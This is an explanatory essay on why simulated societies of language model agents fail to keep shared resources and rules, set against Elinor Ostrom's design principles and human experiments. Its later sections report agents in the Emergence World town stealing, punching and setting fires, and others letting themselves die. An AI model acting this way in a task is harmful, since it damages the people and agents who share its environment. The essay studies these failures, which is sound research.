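# Why societies of language model agents fail to sustain norms and institutions

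## What does it mean for a society of language model agents to fail?

A society of language model agents, or agent society, is a group of AI programs that act repeatedly in a shared environment and affect one another. Researchers build these societies in simulation and leave the agents to govern themselves. For example, five agents fish one lake, seven agents pay into a common pot, or ten agents live in a town with a police station and a town hall. Many groups do badly. Some fish out the lake, some add to their constitution while crime keeps rising, and some starve. Other groups, under the same rules, last until the simulation ends.

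Human groups have always faced problems of this kind, and economists had a formal model of overfishing by the 1950s. Much of what scholars know about how people cope with them comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources. Her findings are the obvious benchmark for the agents' record.

### From a model to a society

A language model takes in text and returns text, and by itself it keeps nothing from one call to the next. To turn it into an agent, a programmer writes a loop that calls the model with a role, a memory and a set of permitted actions each time. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built simple agents of this kind for a simulated fishery called GovSim. One agent is a fisherman named John. Each prompt contains his role, the rules of the lake, the date, his stored memories and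 a question about how many tons he would catch that month. The model reasons in writing and ends with a number, and the program removes that many tons from the lake. After the month's discussion, the program calls the model again to get a sentence worth remembering. It stores that sentence and pastes it into later prompts, and John has no other record of earlier months.

Agents can be far more elaborate than this. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose agents have more than 120 tools and three separate memories: a log of events, a diary, and a set of labels for their relationship with each neighbour. Their roles include scientist and conflict mediator. The software also limits what they can do. For example, an agent can vote only when it is in the town hall.

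If five agents like John fish the same lake, each catch changes what is left for the others, and if they can also talk and remember, they can form expectations of one another. They would not be a society if each fished a separate lake. A population is homogeneous if all its agents run on one model and mixed if they run on several.

### Dilemmas, norms and institutions

In a social dilemma, each member gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect. For example, a flatmate who leaves dishes unwashed in a shared kitchen saves ten minutes, but if every flatmate does this, nobody can cook.

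Most of the dilemmas that researchers have set for agents arise from one of two kinds of good. A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. A village well in a dry summer is one example, and *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) lists ocean fisheries, forests and the atmosphere as others. A public good benefits all members whether or not they paid towards it. A street lamp is an example, and a neighbour who benefits from its light without helping to pay for it is free-riding.

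Economists study public goods with a simple game, which Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted for language models. Each of $N$ players receives $e$ tokens and pays $c_i$ of them into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by $\alpha$, a number between 1 and $N$, and shares it out equally, so that player $i$ ends the round with

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_j c_j}{N}.$$

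With seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a token contributed to the pot returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the player who contributed it. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all seven contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But whatever the others do, a player ends up with more by contributing nothing.

A norm is a shared expectation about how members should act, which others may enforce. For example, people queue at a bus stop and glare at anyone who pushes in. An institution is a lasting set of rules about who may do what, who decides, and what happens when someone breaks the rules. In a lending library, members may borrow books, a board sets the terms, and people who return books late pay a fine. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, says a rule differs from a norm by having an "or else",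 meaning that somebody has the job of punishing those who break it.

Researchers use the word "institution" in different senses. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* treats institutions as lasting regularities in what people do, so by that definition a law that everyone ignores is hardly an institution. The narrower sense, a standing set of rules, is more useful for agents because it allows for a group that has an institution but doesn't use it. In some experiments, the norm is an explicit text. In the simulation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes a norm for the group in about a sentence, all of them vote, and the program sends the winning text to everyone before the next round.

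### The lake and its arithmetic

GovSim puts five agents on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month every agent privately names a catch, and the program carries out all five at once. If together they ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish ton by ton at random until none are left. A moderator then announces what each agent took, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. Below 5 tons the stock collapses for good. A run lasts at most twelve months, and the survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource gets that far. (GovSim also has a pasture and a polluted river, with the same mathematics underneath.)

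The sustainability threshold is the most the group can take in a month without leaving less for the next. Piatti and colleagues write it as

$$f(t) = \max\{x : g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\},$$

where $h(t)$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $g$ is the growth multiplier. Fish double, so $g = 2$ and the condition reduces to $x \le h(t)/2$: the group may take half of whatever is there. On a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 each. Leaving half the lake's capacity is also how to get the most out of it over time, and a standard fishery model from 1954 puts the best stock at the same halfway point, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts.

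The margin for error is thin. The table gives the stock at the start of each month if the agents never adjust.

| Month | All five take 10 | Four take 10, one takes 11 | All five take 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 30, then empty |
| 5 | 100 | 70 | – |
| 6 | 100 | 38, then empty | – |

If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons stay in the lake and it refills to 100 by the next month. If each takes 11, the group takes 55, and the lake starts the first four months with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons. In the fourth month the agents try to take 55 tons again and empty it. If only one agent takes 11 tons each month and the others take 10, the lake is emptied in the sixth month.

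The decline speeds up every month. If the current stock is $h$ and the group takes a total of $H$ every month, next month's stock is $2(h - H)$, so the gap between $2H$ and the stock doubles each time. For $H = 55$, the gap starts at 10 and grows to 20, 40 and 80. Early on, the damage is easy to miss and easy to repair. After one month at 11 tons each, one month at 8 tons each refills the lake. After two months at 11, the agents would have to drop to 4 to refill it in a month. After three, even a month without fishing only brings the stock back to 60.

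Each agent earns 120 tons over the year if all five take 10 tons a month, but an average of only 39 if they all take 11. A single agent can still gain by taking more than its share. Suppose the lake is full and one agent takes an extra ton on top of the group's usual 50. The next month the lake holds 98 tons, so the group must catch 2 tons less than usual to bring it back to 100. If all five share that cut equally, the offender gains 1 ton and gives up 0.4, while the group as a whole gains 1 and loses 2.

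This does not make overfishing the best choice for a selfish agent. An agent that fished alone and cared only about its own long-run income would take 50 tons a month. It would take more only in a month it knew to be the last, and the GovSim prompt does not name a last month. Greed and shortsightedness can each empty the lake, and it is often impossible to tell from the catches alone which was the cause.

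### Ways to fail

The most obvious failure is to exhaust the resource, and GovSim's agents often did. Even the best of the fifteen models sustained its resource to the end in only about half of its runs. But whether a group counts as surviving depends on the measure. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery in which each agent needs 7 tons a round and drops out permanently once its catch and savings cannot cover that. When the lake had plenty of fish and the agents had no power to make laws, 72.5% of groups reached the final round with at least one member left, but only 52.5% did so without anyone starving. A group can also preserve the resource but use too little of it. Five agents who each take 1 ton a month will keep the GovSim lake full all year, but will catch only 60 of a possible 600 tons.

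A society can also fail by leaving its institutions unused. In one of Emergence World's towns, all ten agents ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Proposals were put to a vote in the town hall, but no agent voted. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Agents running on o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time.

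Other groups pass laws that change little. The Emergence World town that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash added 12 articles to its constitution in 15 days. Over the same period its agents committed 683 crimes, according to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary of the study, and the total was still rising when the run stopped. The crimes were thefts, punches and arson, which the town's original rules already banned. The count therefore shows that the agents broke the most basic rules while adding new ones, but it doesn't measure how well they followed the articles they wrote. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, point out that nothing in the town enforced any rule. Agents could file complaints at the police station, but these had no effect.

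A society can also die out through inaction. In Emergence World, agents lose energy over time and must act to earn more. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only 2 crimes, the second fewest after the town that ran on Anthropic's Claude, but all of them died within seven days because they did not take the actions needed to survive. Crime counts alone are therefore not enough to judge whether a society has failed.

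Finally, a group can have a working norm and lose it. Piatti and colleagues gave four agents three months to settle on a sustainable catch, then added a fifth that had not seen those months and was told to maximise its own profit. In some runs the four persuaded the newcomer to accept a moderate catch, but in others cooperation broke down. The survival rate dropped from 53% to 33%. Real groups change members all the time, so a norm is weak if it holds only among those who were there when it formed.

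### Three explanations

One possible cause is the agents themselves. The model may be unable to work out the consequences of its catches, or it may understand them and take the fish anyway. If so, changing the model while keeping the lake and the rules fixed should change the outcome, and new rules should do little to help a bad model. One way to distinguish the two cases is to tell the agent the threshold, which should help if it lacks foresight but may not if it is selfish. A language model can do the calculation needed to foresee the consequences. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has agents consider whether their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same resource. In a sample run, all five agents ask for 10 tons in the first month without anyone having proposed that amount.

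The institutional explanation is that societies fail because they lack monitoring and sanctions. Monitoring means checking the state of the resource and what each member does, and a sanction is a penalty or reward for breaking or keeping a rule. GovSim already provides monitoring, since the moderator announces every catch, but its agents can do nothing to an overfisher except complain. If missing sanctions are the problem, the same models on the same lake should last longer once they can punish. However, enforcing a rule leaves the enforcer worse off while everyone shares the benefit, which is known as the second-order dilemma. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, a punisher spends 1 token to take 3 from a free-rider. The power to punish may therefore achieve nothing, because each agent waits for another to use it.

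The third candidate is the environment, meaning how much there is to share, how fast it grows back and how much of the consequences the agents can see. If the environment explains failure, the same agents under the same rules will succeed in one world and fail in another. Rehm varied both the lake and whether agents could write binding laws, so his experiment bears on this view and the institutional one. When the lake could sustain a catch of 50 tons and the agents needed 35, law-making raised the share of groups that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. This result is only suggestive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for his six comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 tons, too little to feed the five agents under any fishing rule, the share was zero without law-making and 2.5% with it.

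To tell the three explanations apart, an experiment has to change one factor and hold the other two constant, and few do this cleanly. Emergence World varied only the model, so the differences between its four single-model towns are evidence about models. But no town had any enforcement, so the study cannot show whether enforcement would have saved the towns that died. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with agents running on xAI's Grok and added sanctions. The worst offender carried on as before, but its behaviour came largely from the role its prompt gave it. Because the role is part of the agent, this result seems to support the agents explanation without showing that the underlying model is at fault.

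## How do human groups keep a shared resource from ruin?

On the GovSim lake, an agent that takes an extra ton keeps all of it and bears only a fifth of the damage. William Forster Lloyd sketched the same reasoning about cattle in an 1833 pamphlet, and in 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin made it famous as the tragedy of the commons.

In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, the best-known passage of his 1968 essay, Hardin asks readers to picture a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps everything it sells for, which Hardin counts as +1. The extra grazing hurts every herd, so his share of the harm is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the cow, then another. Hardin concluded that because every other herdsman reasons the same way, they all end in ruin.

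Suppose there are $n$ herdsmen, and adding one cow reduces the grazing for all the herds by a total of $d$ cows' worth. The cow's owner gains 1 and loses $d/n$, so he benefits from adding it as long as $d < n$. The group loses as soon as $d > 1$. With ten herdsmen, each has a reason to add cows that do up to ten times as much harm as good. In Hardin's own figures, $d$ is exactly 1 and the group breaks even, so the tragedy occurs only if the pasture is already crowded enough that $d > 1$. Hardin acknowledged that war, poaching and disease could keep the herds small enough to prevent this for centuries.

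Hardin's general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which leaves open who agrees and who coerces. For overcrowded national parks, he suggested selling them or rationing entry by price, merit, lottery or queue. Many scholars concluded that a government or a private owner had to take over any shared resource. Hardin later narrowed the claim, writing in Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. He wrote that the ruin starts when one selfish user gains an advantage over the restrained ones, who then notice that they are losing out and give up their restraint.

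### Ostrom's reply

Hardin's herdsmen, like the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, never talk to one another and cannot change the rules. But the police keep the suspects apart on purpose, and nobody does that to the users of a pasture. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) argued that researchers should find out case by case whether users can change their own situation. She and her colleagues at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies by anthropologists, historians, engineers and others. Few of the studies recorded the information the team needed, but the team could code 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, and 11 had no organisation at all. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among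 government-run systems.

Ostrom had hoped to find the particular rules that make a system last. Her team counted 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how much they may take, when and where, but the rules that went with success differed from place to place. So she looked for more general features that the lasting systems shared and the failed ones lacked, and presented eight of them as "design principles" in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The fishers and farmers had not had these principles in mind, and Ostrom later thought that "best practices" might have been a less confusing name.

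Ostrom's view of the individual also differs from Hardin's. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) explain in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* that she assumed fallible people who adopt norms and whose behaviour depends on what others do. Such people will hold back if their neighbours do too, but they need some assurance that their neighbours will. On this account, the principles work by reducing that uncertainty so that trust can build.

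### The eight principles on an irrigation ditch

The acequias of the Taos Valley in New Mexico are irrigation ditches that the farmers along them own and run together, and their water is a common-pool resource. Cox studied these ditches for his dissertation, and his review with Arnold and Villamayor Tomás uses them to illustrate several principles. The review also describes places where the principles were missing.

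The first principle is clear boundaries, both around the resource and around the group allowed to use it. On an acequia, members with land on the ditch hold the rights to water. Without a boundary, users have little reason to hold back, because strangers can take what they leave. In many inshore fisheries, villagers limit fishing mainly by keeping outsiders out.

Second, the rules should suit local conditions, and people should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. In a normal year, an acequia divides water among its members by how much land each owns, and members owe labour and money for upkeep on the same basis. In a drought, the rule changes so that every member has enough to survive. A rule that ignores local conditions can do harm. In Dhulikhel, Nepal, the municipality banned villagers from taking anything from the forest, even the leaf litter and fallen twigs they had always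 collected. Villagers widely ignored the ban, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

Under the third principle, collective choice, most of the people bound by the rules can take part in changing them. Acequia members elect their officers and vote on the ditch's rules. Local users are usually the first to see that conditions have changed, but without a say they cannot change the rules in response. However, a formal right to take part is not enough. Residents of Endabeg, a village in Tanzania, belonged to an assembly with authority over the communal grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective and their management of the land failed.

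The fourth is monitoring, by the users themselves or by people who answer to them. Farmers on an acequia irrigate one section of the ditch at a time before moving to the next, so others can see anyone who takes water out of turn. This takes almost no extra effort. Hired guards can also work, but it matters who supervises them. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, households paid two guards and checked their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were cutting too much timber.

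Under the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, a first or minor offence brings a light penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring heavier ones. A small fine lets an offender know that others have noticed, without driving away somebody who made a mistake. An acequia can cut off the water of a member who has not paid dues or done the required work, and each acequia largely decides for itself how to deal with lesser offences. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties in their rules, but only one applied them strictly, and only that one managed its forest well.

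Users will also disagree about what the rules mean and who broke them, so the sixth principle is a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Neighbouring acequias have long taken water disputes to court, and agreements that local probate courts approved more than a century ago are still the basis for how they share water. Fishers on India's Chilika Lake had nothing that worked as well. When outsiders began to compete with the traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, the conflict grew until four people were shot in 1999.

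The seventh principle is that the government lets users make their own rules. Users have little reason to work on rules that an official can cancel at any time. New Mexico law recognises acequias as public bodies with powers of their own. By contrast, some projects in West Africa in the 1990s tried to give rural communities authority over resources, but failed partly because they overlooked the institutions those communities already had.

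The last principle, nested enterprises, applies to resources that are part of something larger. Each acequia divides up its own water, and agreements between acequias divide up the river. Without these agreements, the river could run dry before it reached the last acequia, even if every acequia were well run.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

In the field, a group that monitors well often differs from its neighbours in other ways too, so it is hard to say what any one principle contributes. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested two elements separately: the chance to make agreements and the power to punish. In each round, eight people at computer terminals divided their tokens between a safe market, which paid a fixed amount $w$ per token, and a shared one. A player with $e$ tokens who put $x_i$ of them into the shared market earned

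$$u_i = w(e - x_i) + \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\,F\Big(\sum_j x_j\Big),$$

where $F$ is the shared market's total return. Like the catch of a fishery with more and more boats, $F$ rises at first and then falls. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared market, but players who each looked after themselves would put in 8 apiece, or 64 in all.

Because $F$ is quadratic, a group that puts in $X$ tokens earns a surplus over the safe market's rate proportional to $X(72 - X)$. This product is 1,296 at 36 tokens, the maximum, and 512 at 64, so selfish play earns about 40% of the possible surplus. At 72 tokens the surplus is zero. The net yield in the table is the share of the possible surplus that groups earned, before and after subtracting the cost of punishing and being punished.

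| Treatment | Net yield | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no talk, no sanctions | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed sanctions, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion and imposed sanctions | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, group rejected sanctions | 56% | 56% |
| One discussion, group chose its own sanctions | 93% | 90% |

With no talk and no sanctions, people did worse than predicted for selfish players. A yield of 21% is about what a group would earn if it put in 68 tokens every round. Talking helped a great deal, although standard game theory predicts it would make no difference, since nobody could enforce a promise. Players saw only the group's total after each round and could not tell who had cheated, so they scolded the unknown offender at the next meeting.

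The power to punish worked badly by itself. Players could pay a fee to fine someone else, and they did this so often that the cost exceeded the gain. Most fines hit people who had overused the shared market, but a few seemed to be revenge by fined players on those who had shown restraint. Groups that talked, decided to have sanctions and set the terms themselves did best. Because these groups selected themselves, they may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the gap between 90% and 56% probably overstates what choosing sanctions does for a typical group.

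The players here could talk without giving anything up, but outside the laboratory somebody has to organise the meeting and others have to spend an evening at it. *Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment* (2023) therefore treats communication as a public good in its own right, one that people have to contribute to before they can benefit from it.

A field experiment in Colombia, which Ostrom describes, compared talk with an outside rule. Villagers from ten communities that depended on local resources played a similar game about time spent in a forest. In five villages, players could talk face to face after the opening rounds. In the other five, the experimenters announced a legal limit set at the best level for the group. Each round, players had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected, with a penalty if they were over the limit. The villagers under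 the official limit took more from the forest than those who could only talk. Such a low inspection rate is a weak test of enforcement in general, but it is realistic for rural areas in developing countries.

### Why people pay to punish

Because of the second-order dilemma, selfish players should leave it to others to punish free-riders. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested whether people would punish anyway. Groups of four played the public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every member. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Among people who stayed in the same group throughout, 53% contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while 82.5% contributed all their tokens in the last round with it. People also paid to punish in groups whose members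 changed every round, where a punisher would not benefit if the offender reformed.

In an experiment reported in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 people chose before each of 30 rounds between a group with rewards and punishments and a group with neither. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. Its members contributed more and more while cooperation in the other group collapsed. By the end, more than nine in ten people were in the sanctioning group, contributing nearly everything. Most of those who moved there raised their contributions straight away. The second-order dilemma was easier to solve in this group than in theory, because once almost everyone contributes, there is hardly anyone to punish and enforcement costs little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted the experiment's design for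 language models.

### When punishment backfires

In these simple games, players choose a number and then see what the others chose, and in a public goods game anyone can tell that a contribution of 0 is free-riding. Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, built a game closer to a real fishery. Five people moved around a 29-by-29 grid on a screen in real time, collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens grew in empty cells at a rate that depended on how many tokens were left nearby. A group that grabbed everything would get little more than the 210 tokens on the grid at the start. A patient group could collect about 665 in four minutes by keeping the grid half full and clearing it just before the end.

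The 165 participants were split into 33 groups. Each group played three periods with text chat, punishment or both, and three periods with neither. About half of the groups started with neither, and these groups emptied the grid of tokens in about 90 seconds, faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Chat helped, and a common plan was for everybody to wait a while at the start so that the tokens could multiply.

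Punishment without chat did not help. Players could spend one token to take two from somebody else, and when groups gained this option after three periods without it, they collected fewer tokens, even before subtracting the cost of punishing. Combining chat with punishment worked, but earnings fell once the experimenters removed both. Earnings did not fall significantly in groups that had only had chat, or in groups that could have punished but never did. Using punishment seems to have weakened the groups' agreements, although groups that punished may have had weaker agreements to begin with.

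The players' explanations suggest a reason. Those who could chat mostly punished people for breaking an agreement. Those who couldn't chat punished people for moving too fast or having too many tokens, though they had never agreed on how fast was too fast. Players without chat also said they held back from punishing because they feared retaliation, which nobody in the groups with chat mentioned. Players retaliated 13% of the time without chat and 9% of the time with it.

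*The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (2012) makes the same distinction in general terms. The option to punish becomes an institution in Ostrom's sense only when shared rules guide its use. *Punish and Voice* (2013) tested a similar idea in a public goods game with groups of four. Some groups could punish, some could send messages about what people ought to contribute, and some could do both. Punishment worked better when it came with a message about the norm.

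People in different societies disagree about who deserves punishment. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the same public goods game played by 1,120 participants in 16 cities. When players could punish each other, those in Boston contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while those in Athens contributed fewer than 6. In some cities, people punished high contributors about as heavily as free-riders. Punishing high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Part of the motive was probably revenge, but whatever the motive, punishing people for contributing gives them a good reason to stop.

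Groups can prevent the punishment of high contributors themselves if they can decide who may be punished. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005) let players vote on this. No group ever voted to allow the punishment of high contributors, although many individuals had been willing to punish them when no rule prevented it. Most groups eventually allowed the punishment of low contributors and went on to contribute a great deal. The experiment is perhaps the clearest laboratory support for combining sanctions with collective choice.

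### How good is the evidence for the principles?

Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine studies that argued mainly from theory averaged 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from people who were not testing the principles against cases. Cox and colleagues also coded 77 cases as successes or failures and recorded whether each principle was present, after splitting three of the principles into two parts each. The table shows how often groups succeeded with and without each one.

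| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear group of users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear limits of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
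| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle is associated with success, and the association is statistically significant at the 5% level for all but the eighth. The result is strongest for accountable monitors, since only one group that had them failed. It is weaker for graduated sanctions, where seven of the 20 groups that had them failed. This fits the laboratory finding that the power to punish does little on its own.

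These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Most case studies do not mention every principle, so each row covers a different set of between 22 and 63 cases. An author who has watched a group succeed may also be more likely to notice and describe its good monitoring. And well-organised groups tend to have several principles at once, so the rows cannot show which ones caused their success.

The poor condition of a resource can also lead people to monitor it. In a study of 95 community forests in India, forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, probably because villagers hired guards when the forest was already in trouble. A study of 178 groups of forest users found that forests were denser where users monitored more, even after allowing for how organised the group was and how much it depended on the forest. This is better evidence that monitoring helps, but it is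 still a correlation.

Critics also object that Ostrom started from systems that had lasted a long time, and that the features these systems share may have little to do with why they lasted. The objection is weaker than it first seems, because Ostrom compared these systems with failed ones and the later review also included many failures (30 of the 63 cases in the table's first row, for example). It still has some force, because nobody drew the cases at random. Groups that fell apart before any researcher arrived are probably missing, and some of them might have followed the principles.

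Other critics think the list leaves out what matters most. Singleton and Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups could follow the principles because they were communities whose members were all vulnerable to one another. Harkes, who studied Indonesian fisheries, found that the real "glue" was trust, legitimacy and transparency. In Zimbabwe's Nkayi District, Cleaver found that people preferred long negotiation to sanctions, and that the village best at managing its water was also good at farming and at holding parties. Access to markets can also weaken a system, perhaps because people who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the shared resource. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and suggest treating the principles as factors that make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

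An experiment can at least settle which came first. Paterson (2023) had three groups play an adapted version of the board game Catan with a shared resource, and introduced and then removed all eight principles. The resource almost always crashed without the principles and did not crash with them. Three groups is a very small sample, and because the principles were introduced together, we cannot tell which ones were needed.

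Paterson also supplied the principles, which real groups have to come up with on their own. The principles describe what a lasting institution looks like but give little guidance on how a group without one should create it. Telling people the principles may not help much. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from regulatory failure*, cite field evidence that groups often fail to make the principles work because they do not understand the reasons behind them or how to apply them.

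Their own experiment had 288 students manage a simulated resource for real money. Some groups began with neither talk nor sanctions, some with both, and some with sanctions but no talk, which left the sanctions open to abuse. Half of the groups then received guidance that prompted them to discuss whether and why to use sanctions. Groups that began with neither or both soon reached voluntary agreements and cooperated moderately well, but they never learned how sanctions could help them do better. Among the groups that began with abusive punishment, those without guidance gave up on sanctions or built cruder systems. Those with guidance learned to coordinate their sanctions and use them with restraint, and they managed the resource better. A bad start was therefore useful only to groups that had outside help in making sense of it.

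## What happened when agents were left to run a simulated town?

A simulated town gives agents much more to do than the laboratory experiments gave people, who had one resource to look after and a few ways to do it. Agents in a town can make friends, hold meetings and pass laws. In Emergence World, they also had to keep themselves alive and could rob one another.

The first well-known town of this kind was Smallville, which Park and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). Each of its 25 agents kept a log of what it observed, scored the entries for importance and wrote summaries that shaped its later plans. One agent started out wanting to throw a Valentine's Day party. The invitation spread by word of mouth over two simulated days, and several guests turned up. The agents were worse at unwritten rules. Some walked into shops after closing time or entered a one-person bathroom while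 another agent was inside. These look like misunderstandings, because the agents didn't compete for anything they needed to survive and so had little reason to break a norm on purpose.

Project Sid (2024), by the company Altera, put larger groups of agents into the video game Minecraft. In one test, a constitution required agents to put a fifth of their goods into communal chests whenever a tax fell due. A few agents campaigned for or against the tax, the others voted on amendments, and payments then moved toward what the amended law required. So agents can follow a written rule and adjust when it changes. But the experimenters supplied the constitution and the voting procedure and called for each tax payment, and the simulation lasted only about four hours.

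### A town with theft and arson

Emergence World ran for much longer, 15 days. Akkil and colleagues at the startup Emergence AI made five copies of one town and put ten agents in each. Every town had the same map, ten roles, starting resources and rules. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

An agent dies if its energy runs out, and to recharge it has to go home and spend credits. It starts with three credits and can earn more every few days by presenting its work to the others, who vote on grants. It can also ask for gifts, or steal. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, but the victim and any bystanders learn who did it. Agents can also punch one another and set fire to buildings, which closes the buildings for four hours.

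Akkil and colleagues list theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding as prohibited, but the prompts they published don't ban deception or hoarding. The prompts describe violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the arson tool comes with a warning that arson is an extreme criminal act. The five articles of the starting constitution don't ban any of these five behaviors.

The prompts also encourage some of what they forbid. Agents have to keep up an "influence" score, and the list of ways to raise it includes punching and intimidating others, next to a note that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's job is to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's instructions include "Take what you can". The arson tool is meant for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which gives some support to critics who think such agents are acting out a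 story. All five towns used the same prompts, so the prompts don't explain why the towns turned out differently. But they make the crime totals a poor guide to how often these models would steal or fight under a neutral prompt.

A proposal becomes law when 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as one vote, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more. Laws can change the constitution, move credits between agents or delete an agent, so the agents could create a penalty by voting for one.

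### Five outcomes

The table gives the result of one run per town. The approval figures are shares of individual votes. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* reports the number of proposals in each town but wrongly describes the approval figures as the share of proposals that passed.

| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
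| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 |

The GPT-5-mini agents let their energy run out and died within a week, having done very little. They made two proposals and voted on neither, although the constitution makes taking part a civic duty. Fewer than a quarter of the town's buildings were visited by three or more agents. Agents can label their relationships with one another, but this town used about one of the 90 possible labels.

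Running out of energy in the town differs from overfishing the GovSim lake, where an agent that holds back can still starve because of what the others take. An agent in the town that earned credits and went home to recharge would have survived even if its neighbours did neither. So the GPT-5-mini town looks more like ten agents separately failing the same task than a group failing to cooperate. The agents would have had to vote for an institution before it could help them, and it could have saved them only by getting them to look after themselves.

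The Grok agents started fighting within hours. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Anchor hit back at once. About an hour later Flora, the resource strategist, stole Anchor's credits. By the end of the first day five agents had broken the rules, and within four days all ten were dead. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to the ample time agents had to develop distinct personalities. That explanation can't be right for this town, where the crimes began almost immediately.

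Punches could not have killed the Grok agents directly, because an agent in Emergence World dies only if it runs out of energy or the others vote to delete it. The Gemini and Grok towns also both averaged about 46 crimes a day over their runs, yet every Gemini agent survived. The Gemini agents did start more slowly, however. By the fourth day, a classifier had flagged 131 violations in their town and 315 in the Grok town.

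Crime could still have killed Grok agents indirectly, since theft takes the credits they need to recharge and arson can shut them out of their homes. But it doesn't explain at least one of the deaths. The Grok agent playing Mira, the behaviour analyst, had about 15 credits but never recharged, even while it told everyone that its energy was at zero and begged for one more credit.

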